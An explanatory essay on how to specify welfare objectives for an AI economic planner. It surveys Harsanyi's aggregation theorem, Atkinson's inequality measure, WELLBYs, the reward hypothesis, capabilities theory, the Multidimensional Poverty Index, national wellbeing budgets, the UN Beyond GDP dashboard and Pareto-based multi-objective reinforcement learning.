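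Suppose a coin toss leaves one person with 36 and the other with 4. An egalitarian thinks this inequality matters even if both agreed to the toss. Greaves acknowledges that anyone who values equality of well-being for its own sake has a principled reason to reject the unanimity condition for lotteries. Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, whom she cites, object to the condition because they argue that people are the authority on their own tastes, but that their factual beliefs deserve less deference. If everyone supports a tariff because each wrongly expects to gain, their agreement is poor evidence that the tariff is good. Peter Diamond questioned whether the independence condition should apply to society at all, since society may care that a lottery was fair.

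The theorem also leaves the weights open. Because each person's utility has an arbitrary unit, multiplying one person's numbers by ten and dividing their weight by ten leaves the weighted sum unchanged. Greaves agrees with critics that Harsanyi reached only a weighted form of utilitarianism. Harsanyi's other argument leads to equal weights. He imagined an impartial observer with an equal chance of being any member of society. An observer who follows expected-utility theory would want to maximize average utility. Rawls put people behind a similar veil of ignorance and concluded that they would give priority to the worst-off position. Greaves traces the disagreement to Rawls's rejection of standard decision theory. But even Harsanyi's observer has to compare different people's lives, so this argument still needs a common unit of utility.

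### Is it welfare that Harsanyi adds up?

Amartya Sen, and later the economist John Weymark, raised a different objection. Suppose Ana is indifferent between 25 coins for certain and a fair coin toss for 0 or 100. If we set her utility at 0 with no coins and 10 with 100, it must be 5 with 25, the average of the two. These numbers describe her attitude to risk, and Sen and Weymark asked why they should also measure how well off she is.

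Ana's well-being might instead rise in direct proportion to her coins, so 25 coins take her a quarter of the way from 0 to 100. She would then be accepting 25 coins in place of a toss that pays 50 on average because she is cautious. In that case, a planner that adds up von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities is adding up the square roots of people's well-being, which is a prioritarian sum because it gives extra weight to people who are badly off. Harsanyi's mathematics is correct on either interpretation, but his conclusion is utilitarian only if these utilities measure well-being itself.

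In 1976 Sen made the point through an imagined conversation. The character who speaks for him bases his welfare numbers on introspection and does not expect them to match observed behaviour. In 1977 Harsanyi called this position a "camouflage operation", objecting that it meant maximizing exactly the sum he recommended while refusing to call its terms welfare.

Greaves defends Harsanyi by questioning whether there was ever a fact about the right scale for well-being that he could get wrong. Ana is better off with 100 coins than with 25, but it is much less clear that words like "well-being" were ever precise enough to settle whether the first 25 coins gave her half of the total benefit or a quarter. Greaves argues that before decision theory, these words did not determine which of several scales to use. Harsanyi proposed one way to make them precise and then asked whether utilitarianism was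 true on that scale. Greaves tentatively concludes that no one could coherently ask more of him.

If Greaves is right, a designer who uses von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities is not mistaken about what welfare is. But the theorem supports adding up utilities only when they come from attitudes to risk. A designer who takes utilities from a satisfaction survey, or picks a convenient curve, needs another argument for adding them up. The same applies to the tax simulations, because nobody has argued that their values of η match how people behave under risk.

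### What each formula has to compare

A welfare function needs some way to compare people, but different functions need different comparisons.

| Rule | What the planner must know |
|---|---|
| Sum | Whether one person's gain is larger than another person's loss |
| Minimum | Whether one person is worse off than another |
| Geometric mean | A meaningful zero for each person, but no comparison between people |
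| Other power means | A zero and a unit that everyone shares |

Readers can check the first two rows with the two-person table from the first section, where the utilities were 4 and 36 under policy A, 12 and 20 under B, and 14 and 14 under C. Subtracting 30 from each of Person 2's utilities leaves every gain and loss the same size. A still has the highest sum, but the highest minimum moves from C to A because Person 2 now looks worse off than Person 1 under B and C. Replacing all the original utilities with their logarithms preserves who is worse off than whom, so C still has the highest minimum, but it changes the sizes of gains and losses, and the highest sum moves from A to B.

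Sen (1977), in *On Weights and Measures*, and Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, started instead from the comparisons that are possible and asked which rules could use them. D'Aspremont and Gevers considered rules that depend only on utilities, respect Pareto improvements and treat everyone alike. If the planner can compare people's gains and losses but not their levels of utility, the only such rule is to add up utilities. If the planner can compare only levels, and the rule must also ignore people whom a decision doesn't affect and meet a mild equity condition, the only one is leximin, which ranks outcomes by the utility of the worst-off person and breaks ties by that of the next worst-off. If the planner can make no comparisons between people, Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem applies.

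Designers who don't believe that anyone can compare the size of one person's gain with another's loss should not use a sum of individual utilities. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argues in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that such scepticism goes too far, and that questions of equality and distribution require these comparisons. He draws on Francis Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive. If that increment counts the same for everyone, it provides the shared unit that a sum requires. The tax simulations get their shared unit more simply, by giving all agents the same utility formula.

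### Caring about distribution with one number

A common complaint about single welfare functions is that they ignore inequality. This is true of total income, but not of the prioritarian functions from the first section, which Adler defends:

W = Σ g(w_i)

Here w_i is the well-being of person i, and g is the curve that flattens as it rises.

With three or more people, four conditions imply a sum of the form above. The score should go up when someone gains and nobody loses, it should not depend on people's names, it should not jump when well-being changes slightly, and people whom a choice does not affect should have no influence on it. If a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one must also count as an improvement whenever it keeps their order the same, g must rise more slowly as well-being increases. If multiplying everyone's well-being by the same number must never change the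 ranking of options, the function must be a power mean, with only p left to choose.

Anthony Atkinson (1970), in *On the Measurement of Inequality*, applied a function of this kind to incomes and gave its score a concrete meaning. His "equally distributed equivalent" is the income that would produce the same welfare if everyone had exactly that amount:

y_e = ((1/n) Σ y_i^(1−ε))^(1/(1−ε))

Here y_i is the income of person i and ε (epsilon) measures aversion to inequality. This is the power mean from the first section with p = 1 − ε, so at ε = 1 it becomes the geometric mean. The table applies it to the four small societies used earlier to test the product of equality and productivity.

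| Incomes | Plain average | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 100 | 40.0 | 33.4 | 27.8 | 20.7 |
| 10, 20, 30, 200 | 65.0 | 46.4 | 33.1 | 21.2 |
| 10, 20, 30, 30 | 22.5 | 21.6 | 20.6 | 18.5 |
| 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

At ε = 1, the first society has the same welfare as one in which everyone has an income of 27.8. It could give up about 30% of its income in exchange for perfect equality and be no worse off by this measure. Atkinson's inequality index is this share written as a fraction, which is 0.30 at ε = 1 and 0.48 at ε = 2.

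The AI Economist's product formula gave the first three societies the same score. Atkinson's function ranks the second above the first and the first above the third at every ε, because it gives everyone a positive weight. At high values of ε, the richest person's weight is very small. At ε = 2, an extra 100 coins for them raises the score by only about half a coin. At ε = 3, the equal society scores highest, although its total income is half that of the first.

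When a designer applies Atkinson's function to incomes, ε reflects both how quickly extra money loses value to a person as their income rises and how much extra priority the worse off deserve. Adler's approach separates the two by converting each person's circumstances into well-being before applying the function.

### Putting several goods into one unit

Charles Jones and Peter Klenow (2016), in *Beyond GDP?*, built a measure that combines consumption, leisure, length of life and inequality. Their method is close to Harsanyi's impartial observer. In their comparison of France and the United States, you would live as a randomly chosen person in one of the two countries, and the draw would determine how much you consume, how many hours you work and how long you live. France's "consumption-equivalent welfare" is the factor by which you would have to scale consumption in the United States to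 be indifferent between the two countries.

The main calculation accounts for inequality through risk, without a separate inequality index. Utility rises with the logarithm of consumption, so a person who could end up anywhere in an unequal distribution has lower expected utility than someone certain to consume the average. If log consumption is normally distributed, the loss equals half its variance.

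In 2005, income per person in France was 67% of the US level and consumption was 60%. But French people lived about three years longer than Americans, worked far fewer hours and had less unequal consumption. Each of these advantages added roughly 10 percentage points, which brought French welfare to 92% of the US level. South Africa's income per person was 16% of the US level, but its welfare was about 7%, and short lives accounted for much of the gap. Across the 13 countries that Jones and Klenow studied in detail, welfare and income per person had a correlation of 0.98. GDP is therefore a good guide to which countries are rich and which are poor, but it can badly misstate welfare in a particular country.

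All of this depends on relative values that Jones and Klenow had to choose. To compare years of life with consumption, for instance, they assumed that the remaining life of a 40-year-old American is worth about $6 million. A higher figure would make early death count for more and further lower the scores of countries where people die younger. They also used the same preferences for everyone, although people in different countries may value leisure differently.

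The UK government can put many goods into one unit more directly, by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives. A wellbeing-adjusted life-year, or WELLBY, is a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) sets its value at £13,000, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000, in 2019 prices. If a trial finds that a programme raises participants' life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years, the benefit is £2,600 per person in each of the two years.

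That is still the official value, as far as the public record shows. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's general guide to judging spending proposals, refers officials to the wellbeing guidance for the latest figure. In June 2026 an MP asked whether the Treasury planned to update that guidance, according to *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026) in Hansard, the parliamentary record. The Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, pointed to the 2021 document and announced no new value.

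HM Treasury acknowledges that studies usually assume that a move from 3 to 4 in life satisfaction is worth as much as a move from 7 to 8, and that a one-point change means the same for everyone. Adding up gains across people requires these assumptions. The sum of WELLBYs is therefore a utilitarian total with life satisfaction as utility. It gives no extra priority to people whose satisfaction is low unless the government applies separate distributional weights.

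The monetary value assigned to a harm also depends on how officials estimate it. In a worked example, the WELLBY method puts the cost of sewage flooding inside a home at £145,220 per property, while a survey that asked people to value a lower risk of flooding gives £101,500. HM Treasury suggests the gap partly reflects the difference between living through a flood and imagining one.

The WELLBY shows that a government can use a common unit for very different benefits, but the UK government does not use one number as its whole objective. Under *The Green Book*, officials put benefits into pounds where they can, then must make a "balanced judgement" that also covers risks, distribution and whatever they could not price. An AI planner with a scalar objective would have no equivalent of that judgement, so it would give no weight to anything left out of its function.

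### The reward hypothesis

Reinforcement learning has its own version of the argument for a single function. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that every goal or purpose can be thought of as maximizing the expected total of one numerical signal. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) went further, claiming that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximize reward. They thought a single reward could represent weighted combinations of objectives, as well as different attitudes to time and risk. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputed this and criticized Silver and colleagues for treating multi-objective methods as solutions to special cases.

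Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, replaced the argument with a theorem. They describe a goal as a ranking of lotteries over histories, where a history is a full sequence of observations and actions. If the ranking satisfies the same four axioms that Harsanyi used, some function u gives every history a score. The designer can then reward each step by how much it raises that score. The AI Economist similarly rewards its planner with the change in social welfare since the previous step.

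The difficulty is that such a reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. For a reward that depends only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Together, the five axioms hold exactly when the score of a history has the form

u(step, then the rest) = r(step) + γ(step) × u(the rest)

where r is the reward and γ (gamma) is a discount between 0 and 1. Whatever happens first can reduce how much the rest matters, but it can't reverse the ranking of what follows. The discount is part of the designer's goal, as it was in the AI Economist.

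These conditions rule out some goals that governments have. For example, a planner might want two regions to take turns receiving a grant. The better choice this year then depends on who received it last year, which violates the fifth axiom. The designer can fix this by making the reward depend on last year's recipient too, and Bowling and colleagues report this kind of fix for a similar example.

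A hard limit on an expected total is more troublesome. Suppose a planner must maximize expected income without running a deficit on average. The example below is simpler than Bowling and colleagues' but works the same way.

| Policy | Expected income | Expected budget balance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 |
| B | 10 | −1 |
| C | 5 | +1 |
| Coin toss between A and C | 5.5 | +0.5 |
| Coin toss between B and C | 7.5 | 0 |

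The planner prefers A to B, because B breaks the limit. But it prefers a coin toss between B and C to one between A and C, because both tosses stay within the limit and the first brings more income. This violates independence, so no single reward can represent the goal. A supporter of one welfare function would say that the limit was never quite sensible and that the designer should penalize deficits instead. This view is often reasonable, but a finance ministry that wants a firm rule may not agree.

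Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that several rewards can express more goals than a single reward can, but note that the extra goals all break at least one axiom. Since then, the debate has largely shifted from whether one number can express a goal to which goals should count. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, says that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what "goals and purposes" means. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the theorem and argues that open-ended evolution is a kind of goal-directed behaviour the theorem was not meant to cover.

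*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a single reward can express a goal only if any two outcomes can be compared and any two values share a common measure. A policy designer who thinks that no amount of income can make up for a loss of liberty, or that some pairs of policies cannot be ranked, has to give up either that belief or the single welfare function.

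## The case for measuring welfare in several dimensions

Anyone who writes a single welfare function has to choose its inputs. Defenders of several dimensions argue that neither income nor utility measures everything a government should care about. Some also argue that the things left out cannot be measured in a common unit. A designer could accept the first claim and reject the second, so each needs its own argument.

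### What people can do with what they have

Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, asked what people who believe in equality should want to equalize. He tested several answers by examining how they treat someone with a disability. To follow his argument with invented numbers, suppose two people share 100 coins. One gets 2√x units of utility from x coins. The other has a disability and gets √x, half as much from the same number of coins.

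| What the planner wants | Coins for the disabled person | Coins if that person is unusually cheerful |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total utility | 20 | 20 |
| Equal incomes | 50 | 50 |
| Highest minimum utility | 80 | 50 |

The disabled person gets less out of each coin, so a planner that maximizes total utility also gives them fewer coins, only 20. A planner that raises the lowest utility gives them 80. In the last column, a sunny temperament adds 7.1 units to the disabled person's utility however many coins they have, which makes the two people equally happy with 50 coins each. This second planner then has no reason to give the disabled person anything extra, even though they still struggle to get around.

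Sen thought that all of these rules leave out what he called basic capabilities, meaning a person's ability to do certain basic things, such as move about, eat properly, have clothes and shelter, and take part in the life of the community. Suppose that getting around town costs one person 10 coins and the disabled person 40. A planner who wants both of them to be equally mobile and to have the same amount left over would give the disabled person 65 coins and the other person 35, regardless of how cheerful either of them is.

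People who expect little may report high satisfaction, and a planner that maximizes satisfaction would then direct help elsewhere. This is a problem for any objective based on how people feel, including the UK's wellbeing-adjusted life-year. Sen concluded that feelings cannot be the whole measure, not that they are irrelevant.

In later work, Sen separated capabilities from "functionings", the things a person actually does or is. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving may eat equally little, but only the person fasting could choose to eat. The distinction matters in principle but is hard to apply, because surveys mostly record what people do rather than what they could have done.

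### Primary goods and the indexing problem

The equal-incomes rule is a simplified version of a proposal by John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls judged how well off people are by their "primary goods", things anyone would want whatever their plans in life. They include rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect. His difference principle allows economic inequality only where it benefits the people who have least.

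One advantage of primary goods over utility is that someone who needs champagne to feel as content as other people do with beer gets no extra income under Rawls's rule. But Sen accused Rawls of "fetishism" for counting goods and ignoring what they do for the people who have them. Rawls had warned that hard cases such as disability can distort our moral judgement by arousing pity. Sen replied that leaving them out guarantees the opposite mistake, and that ordinary needs also vary with health, climate, working conditions and body size. Rawls later answered that a legislature could deal with illness and disability once it knew how common they were and what treatment cost. That seems a fair answer about medical care, but it doesn't cover the ordinary variation in needs.

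Anyone who counts several goods needs an index, a rule for combining them into a single level of advantage. Rawls tried to simplify this problem by giving basic liberties absolute priority over economic gains, so the two never trade off, and by arguing that society needs an index only for its least advantaged group.

Identifying the worst-off group can already require an index that weighs primary goods against each other. Suppose one worker has 6 units of income and 2 of leisure, and another has 3 of income and 4 of leisure. If both goods count equally, the totals are 8 and 7, and the second worker is worse off. If leisure counts double, the totals are 10 and 11, and the first worker is worse off. Kenneth Arrow objected in 1973 that weighing different primary goods against each other is in principle as hard as comparing utilities between people, a problem that using primary goods was supposed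 to avoid.

Sen acknowledged that basic capabilities have the same problem. He thought that broad agreement about what matters yields a partial ranking, and that social conventions have to supply the rest. He also noted that a planner could add up people's scores on an index of capabilities, or maximize the lowest score, just as with utility. His argument therefore changes what goes into the welfare function but gives no reason to keep the dimensions separate afterwards.

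### Nussbaum's list

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum wanted the dimensions fixed in advance. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she listed ten central capabilities:

- life
- bodily health
- bodily integrity
- senses, imagination and thought
- emotions
- practical reason
- affiliation
- relations with other species
- play
- control over one's political and material environment

She argued that a just society brings every citizen up to a threshold on all ten, and that having more of one cannot make up for falling short on another. A planner following her would treat the thresholds as requirements and would not set a rate for trading one dimension against another below them.

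Nussbaum criticized Sen for speaking of freedom in general. Rich donors' freedom to spend heavily on political campaigns, for example, may reduce everyone else's political freedom, and without a list of capabilities, a government cannot use the theory to decide which freedom to protect. In *Human Rights and Capabilities* (2005), Sen considers whether his approach needs a full list. He accepted lists made for a particular purpose but objected to one final list drawn up by theorists without public discussion, since people's understanding of what matters changes as they argue about it.

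An AI planner needs a list of dimensions before it starts, so its designer cannot follow Sen in leaving the list open. But the designer can still use Sen's position, which implies that the people concerned should choose the list and be able to change it between runs.

### Values without a common unit

Nussbaum's thresholds assume that some losses cannot be made up for by gains of another kind. Elizabeth Anderson defended this idea in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), arguing that people properly value different things in different ways, such as by using a tool, respecting a stranger or loving a friend. A price measures how much people want something for their own use, but not the other ways they value it.

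She objected, for example, to inferring the value of life from the extra wages that people accept for dangerous work. A miner may take the job because a family depends on the pay, which does not show that he considers it fair compensation for the risk. This is a good reason to distrust a particular number, such as the one that Jones and Klenow assumed for an American's remaining life, but a weaker reason to refuse any number. A government with a limited budget must cap its spending on road safety, and any cap implies a rate of exchange between money and lives, even if nobody had that rate in mind.

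The philosopher Ruth Chang distinguishes values that lack a common unit, which she calls incommensurable, from options that cannot be compared at all. Her best-known argument concerns small improvements. Suppose an official judges that neither a tax cut nor a new clinic is better, and still judges so when the tax cut grows by one coin per household. The original policies were not equal, because if they had been, the extra coin would have made the tax cut better. Chang calls such policies "on a par", and she regards this as a fourth possibility alongside better, worse and equal.

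A single score cannot represent parity, where two policies are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. A planner can represent parity by using a set of scores. Suppose welfare is income plus w times health, and reasonable people accept any value of w from 1 to 3. The planner ranks one policy above another only if the first scores higher at every value in that range, and treats them as on a par if each scores higher at some values.

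| Policy | Income | Health | Score at w = 1 | Score at w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax cut | 10 | 4 | 14 | 22 |
| Larger tax cut | 11 | 4 | 15 | 23 |
| Clinic | 4 | 7 | 11 | 25 |

The clinic ranks neither above nor below either tax cut, even though the larger cut is clearly better than the smaller one. The larger cut would have to add more than 3 units of income, instead of 1, to beat the clinic throughout the range.

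A planner with such a ranking can still fall into a money pump by switching from the larger tax cut to the clinic and then to the smaller tax cut. It can avoid this by never choosing a policy worse than one it has already turned down, but it has to remember its past choices to do so.

Some philosophers, including John Broome, think these cases show only that the word "better" is vague. Others would say the official is unsure which policy is better. The practical result is similar on each view. The designer can rule out policies that lose at every reasonable weight, but has no good basis for having the planner pick a single winner from the rest.

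### What national income leaves out

The economic argument for several dimensions is less ambitious and mostly concerns GDP. The economist Simon Kuznets, who helped design national income accounts, warned that they were a poor guide to a nation's welfare. GDP omits unpaid care at home and includes the sale of timber without subtracting the lost forest. A traffic jam can raise GDP because drivers buy more petrol.

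Nicolas Sarkozy, then president of France, set up a commission on these problems in 2008, led by Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi. Its 2009 report named eight dimensions of well-being:

- material living standards
- health
- education
- personal activities, including work
- political voice and governance
- social connections
- the environment
- insecurity, both economic and physical

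The commission preferred a dashboard of separate indicators to a single index, at least for sustainability. It compared a single index to a car gauge that adds the speed to the amount of fuel left. A driver needs both figures because low fuel and excessive speed call for different responses. The commission also doubted that anyone could reliably price environmental damage that might be irreversible. It was open to indices of quality of life, and asked statistical offices to publish the information people would need to build different ones.

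Jones and Klenow's comparison of whole countries was fairly favorable to GDP as a measure of welfare, but a planner compares policies within one country, where GDP and welfare can move in different directions. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, in *Counting What Counts* (2026), gives the example of Northern America, where GDP grew strongly between 2000 and 2020, but median healthy life expectancy stopped rising in the early 2010s and began to fall even before the COVID-19 pandemic. This is one chosen example, but a government that watched only GDP would have missed the decline in health.

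### Counting deprivations household by household

The 2009 commission also wanted surveys to record several dimensions of each person's welfare, so that researchers could see whether the same people were badly off in all of them. Sabina Alkire and James Foster developed a method that uses such data. Since 2010, the UN Development Programme and Alkire's research centre at Oxford have applied it in the global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI).

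The index has ten indicators, grouped into health, education and living standards, and each group has a third of the total weight. Health covers nutrition and child mortality, and education covers years of schooling and school attendance. These four indicators each have a weight of 1/6. Living standards covers cooking fuel, sanitation, drinking water, electricity, housing and assets, which each have a weight of 1/18. A household's deprivation score is the total weight of the indicators on which it falls short. Everyone in a household with a score of at least one third counts as poor.

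The four households below are invented and have the same number of members.

| Household | Deprived in | Score | Poor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooking fuel, electricity | 2/18 = 0.11 | No |
| 2 | Years of schooling, school attendance | 6/18 = 0.33 | Yes |
| 3 | Nutrition, years of schooling, cooking fuel, sanitation, water, electricity | 10/18 = 0.56 | Yes |
| 4 | Nothing | 0 | No |

Half the people are poor, so the incidence of poverty is 0.5. Intensity is the average score among the poor, here (0.33 + 0.56)/2 = 0.44. The MPI is incidence times intensity, or 0.22. Because it includes intensity, the MPI can change even when the headcount does not. If household 3 also lost its adequate housing, the number of poor people would stay the same but the MPI would rise to 0.24.

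A second society has the same deprivations, but they are distributed differently among households. Households 1 and 2 each lack schooling, clean fuel and electricity. Household 3 has an undernourished member and poor sanitation, and household 4 has a child out of school and no safe water. The scores are 5/18, 5/18, 4/18 and 4/18, all below one third, so the MPI is zero. A dashboard listing the share of households deprived on each indicator would be identical for both societies, although in the first society one household has six of the ten deprivations and another has none.

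That is a problem for people who treat dashboards as the natural alternative to a single number. The example supports Adler's order, in which a designer combines the dimensions of each person's welfare before adding up across people.

The MPI keeps some of a dashboard's detail because analysts can split it by indicator. In the first society, education contributes 56% of the total, living standards 25% and health 19%. But the economist Martin Ravallion argued that governments would do better with separate indices, since the weights in the combined one are hard to defend.

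The cutoff would also give an AI planner odd incentives. Getting household 2's child into school lowers the MPI by 0.083, because the household stops being poor and its remaining deprivation no longer counts. Ending undernourishment in household 3 removes a deprivation of the same weight but lowers the MPI by only 0.042. Connecting household 1 to electricity doesn't change the MPI at all. A planner that minimized the index would therefore tend to help people just past the cutoff before people in much deeper poverty. The index was built to describe poverty, and a designer who wanted to optimize it should probably change the cutoff rule first.

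### Whether wellbeing frameworks changed budgets

New Zealand went further than most countries in tying such measures to public money. In 2019 its Labour government presented a Wellbeing Budget with five priorities, and ministers had to show how their spending proposals served them. According to the Milbank Memorial Fund, the government still allocated core spending on schools, hospitals and roads in the usual way.

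The next year Parliament passed the *Public Finance (Wellbeing) Amendment Act 2020*. It required the finance minister to state wellbeing objectives before the Budget and the government to explain how they had guided its decisions. The Treasury also had to publish a wellbeing report every four years.

There is little evidence that the framework changed spending. The New Zealand Treasury's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025) cites a 2024 assessment by Derek Gill, who found no appreciable difference in major budget decisions, with a few exceptions among small programmes. The Conversation's *Australia's wellbeing budget* is slightly more favourable, reporting that most decisions still concerned marginal changes but that ministers made them differently. The Conversation's *Australia vs New Zealand* attributes part of the extra money for children and mental health in 2021 to public debate about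 wellbeing. None of these sources can show what the budgets would have contained without the framework.

The legal duty was also easy to satisfy. In 2024 a new finance minister, Nicola Willis, declared that the government's general policy goals were also its wellbeing objectives. The Treasury argued for repeal partly because of this overlap, since readers could no longer tell the two sets of priorities apart. It also considered making the duty stricter, but thought later governments would be more likely to repeal a stricter rule.

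The *Public Finance Amendment Act 2026*, which took effect on 1 July 2026, removed the requirements and deleted the words "and wellbeing" from a heading. In the New Zealand National Party's *Fiscal responsibility and disclosure beefed up* (2026), Willis said that the Treasury should give economic and fiscal advice and avoid "hazy feel-good ideas". WEAll Aotearoa, in its *Public Finance Act Submission*, had called the change a step backward for forward-looking government. Most respondents to a 2018 consultation had supported the original duty, and the Treasury's own review panel found that consultation on the repeal was inadequate. A future government can still set wellbeing objectives, but the law no longer requires it to.

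The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 governs how Welsh public bodies make decisions. It sets seven national goals, requires public bodies to set objectives that contribute to them, and created a commissioner to advise and review. The commissioner opposed a new motorway near Newport, which the First Minister cancelled in 2019, citing its cost and environmental damage. The Act may have contributed to the cancellation, though the cost alone might have been enough. When campaigners relied on the Act to challenge a school closure, a High Court judge described its duty as deliberately vague and aspirational. The Welsh Government nevertheless extended the duty to eight more public bodies in 2024.

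Bhutan measures Gross National Happiness with a version of the Alkire-Foster method. Its index covers nine domains, including psychological well-being, time use and culture, and rose from 0.743 in 2010 to 0.781 in 2022. Officials used a separate tool to screen policy proposals. They scored each proposal from 1 to 4 on a list of criteria, added up the scores, and sent back proposals whose total fell below a neutral level. Bhutan is the country best known for rejecting GDP, but it still combined its dimensions into one number to decide on proposals. In 2022 the government dissolved the commission that ran the screening and moved its work to other offices.

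*Budgeting for Wellbeing* (Gaukroger 2025), a review of several countries for Carnegie UK, found promising tools for bringing wellbeing into policy analysis, but the tools had usability problems. These findings suggest that publishing data on more dimensions of welfare does not by itself change what governments spend money on.

### The United Nations dashboard

The UN Secretary-General appointed the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP in May 2025, after member states asked for a small set of indicators to complement GDP. In its May 2026 report, the group proposed a dashboard of 31 indicators. Five cover peace, human rights and the planet; fourteen cover current well-being; six cover equity and inclusion; and six cover the resources that will support future well-being. The indicators range from homicide and fine-particle pollution to loneliness and trust, and they include a multidimensional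 poverty index to capture overlapping deprivations. Nearly half come from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

The Group acknowledged that a dashboard cannot show whether a country is better off overall when some indicators improve and others get worse. It also recommended developing a few headline numbers, but its members could not agree on any. They described two possibilities. The first would adjust household income for inequality, raising it in countries more equal than a fixed reference level and lowering it in others. If the adjustment used the Gini index with a reference level of 0.40, an income of 100 in a country with a Gini of 0.30 might count as 100 × 0.70/0.60, or about 117. The second would also reduce the score for poor results in health, the environment and perhaps other dimensions, using weights based on people's preferences.

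Outside critics wanted the Group to go further. In *Moving beyond GDP is no longer a rhetorical ambition*, the Club of Rome urged it to build an overall index despite disagreement about methods, and to avoid simple averages because a severe shortage in one dimension can limit the value of the others. *Building consensus on societal wellbeing* (2025) argues that GDP remains in use partly because researchers have proposed several hundred alternatives and agreed on none.

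The Group also argued that wellbeing measures last when governments build them into budgeting, and cited New Zealand as one example. New Zealand's Parliament had voted to repeal that arrangement about five weeks before the report came out.

Governments also remain divided over how many measures to use. In a summary of the paper that emerged from consultations in September, the United Nations (2026) reported that some contributors wanted no headline number, some a few and others a single index. According to the UN, a further round of talks in November 2026 is meant to lead to negotiations on a General Assembly resolution.

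### Who ranks the policies

The main objection to a dashboard is that it does not rank policies. If two policies were equally likely to do better on each of 31 independent indicators, one of them would do better on all 31 in about one comparison in a billion. Real indicators tend to move together, so this happens more often in practice, but in most serious choices each policy will still do worse on some indicators. Whoever reads the dashboard then decides which losses matter, and a minister who already prefers one policy can usually find several indicators that support it.

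Defenders reply that somebody has to make this judgement under any system and that a dashboard makes it visible. If a planner reports only that welfare rose by 3%, nobody can tell that health got worse and that income gains outweighed the loss. Nussbaum gives a further reason to keep the loss visible. She thinks a government should ask which option is best and also whether any option avoids serious wrong. If none does, in her view, the government owes something to the people it harms and should try to prevent the same choice from arising again. A net score doesn't show whether every option involved serious wrong.

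This is a strong reason to publish the dimensions, but less clearly a reason to leave them unweighted. The Expert Group observes that building a headline number forces its designers to state their weights, which makes priorities more explicit. A dashboard shows what a policy sacrifices, but it can hide how much of one dimension the minister was willing to give up for a gain in another. Publishing an index's weights reveals that rate, although the index itself can hide the losses. New Zealand's experience suggests that publishing the indicators is not enough to make the reader's judgement visible, since its finance minister could meet the duty to explain by relabelling goals she already had.

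An AI planner cannot train on a dashboard alone. A designer who agrees with Nussbaum can set a minimum level for each dimension, but the planner will also need instructions for when it cannot meet them all. A designer who prefers the commission's dashboard would want the planner to return several policies, showing how each affects every dimension, and let a government choose one.

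## Optimizing several objectives without merging them

To offer a government several policies, a designer has to train the planner differently. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, each action receives a list of numbers, called a vector, instead of a single reward. A tax cut might receive (4, −1), meaning four more units of income and one fewer unit of health. The program adds up each entry separately over time, so it needs no exchange rate between income and health.

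Engineers more often write a single reward, train the program and adjust the reward until the behaviour looks acceptable. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, object that this leaves engineers guessing at trade-offs that other people should make. A government, for example, should decide how the rules for a reservoir balance electricity, irrigation and flood risk. Engineers may also settle for a passable policy without learning that a better one exists. Hayes and colleagues cite a controller for a clutch that had to engage quickly and smoothly. A single reward gave acceptable results, but researchers who later tried several ways of combining the two aims found better policies.

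One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto set contains every policy that no other policy dominates, and their scores form the Pareto front. Switching to a dominating policy is a Pareto improvement if the objectives are the utilities of individual people, but it may not be if they are national totals, such as income and health, because both totals can rise while some people lose.

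### Building a Pareto set

In an invented example, a planner makes one decision in each of two years. Each pair of numbers gives income first and health second.

| First year | Second-year options | Options kept | Two-year totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax cut (4, 0) | (3, 2), (0, 3), (1, 1) | (3, 2), (0, 3) | (7, 2), (4, 3) |
| Clinic (1, 3) | (5, 1), (2, 4), (2, 3) | (5, 1), (2, 4) | (6, 4), (3, 7) |

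The program works backwards from the second year. After a tax cut, it discards (1, 1) because (3, 2) is better on both objectives. After a clinic, it discards (2, 3) because (2, 4) is equal on the first objective and better on the second. This is safe because both options in each comparison follow the same first year, so the worse one stays worse in the totals. The program then adds the first-year rewards, compares all four totals and drops (4, 3), which (6, 4) dominates. This leaves three policies in the Pareto set, with totals of (7, 2), (6, 4) and (3, 7), and the government picks one.

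Pareto Q-learning, which Hayes and colleagues describe, does much the same while still learning the rewards of each action. It stores a set of vectors for each action in each situation, where ordinary Q-learning stores one number, and prunes the dominated vectors. This takes much more computation when actions have uncertain results. If the program has ten good plans for a strong economy next year and ten for a recession, it has to consider a hundred combinations. In 2021, such methods worked mainly on problems small enough to list every situation in a table.

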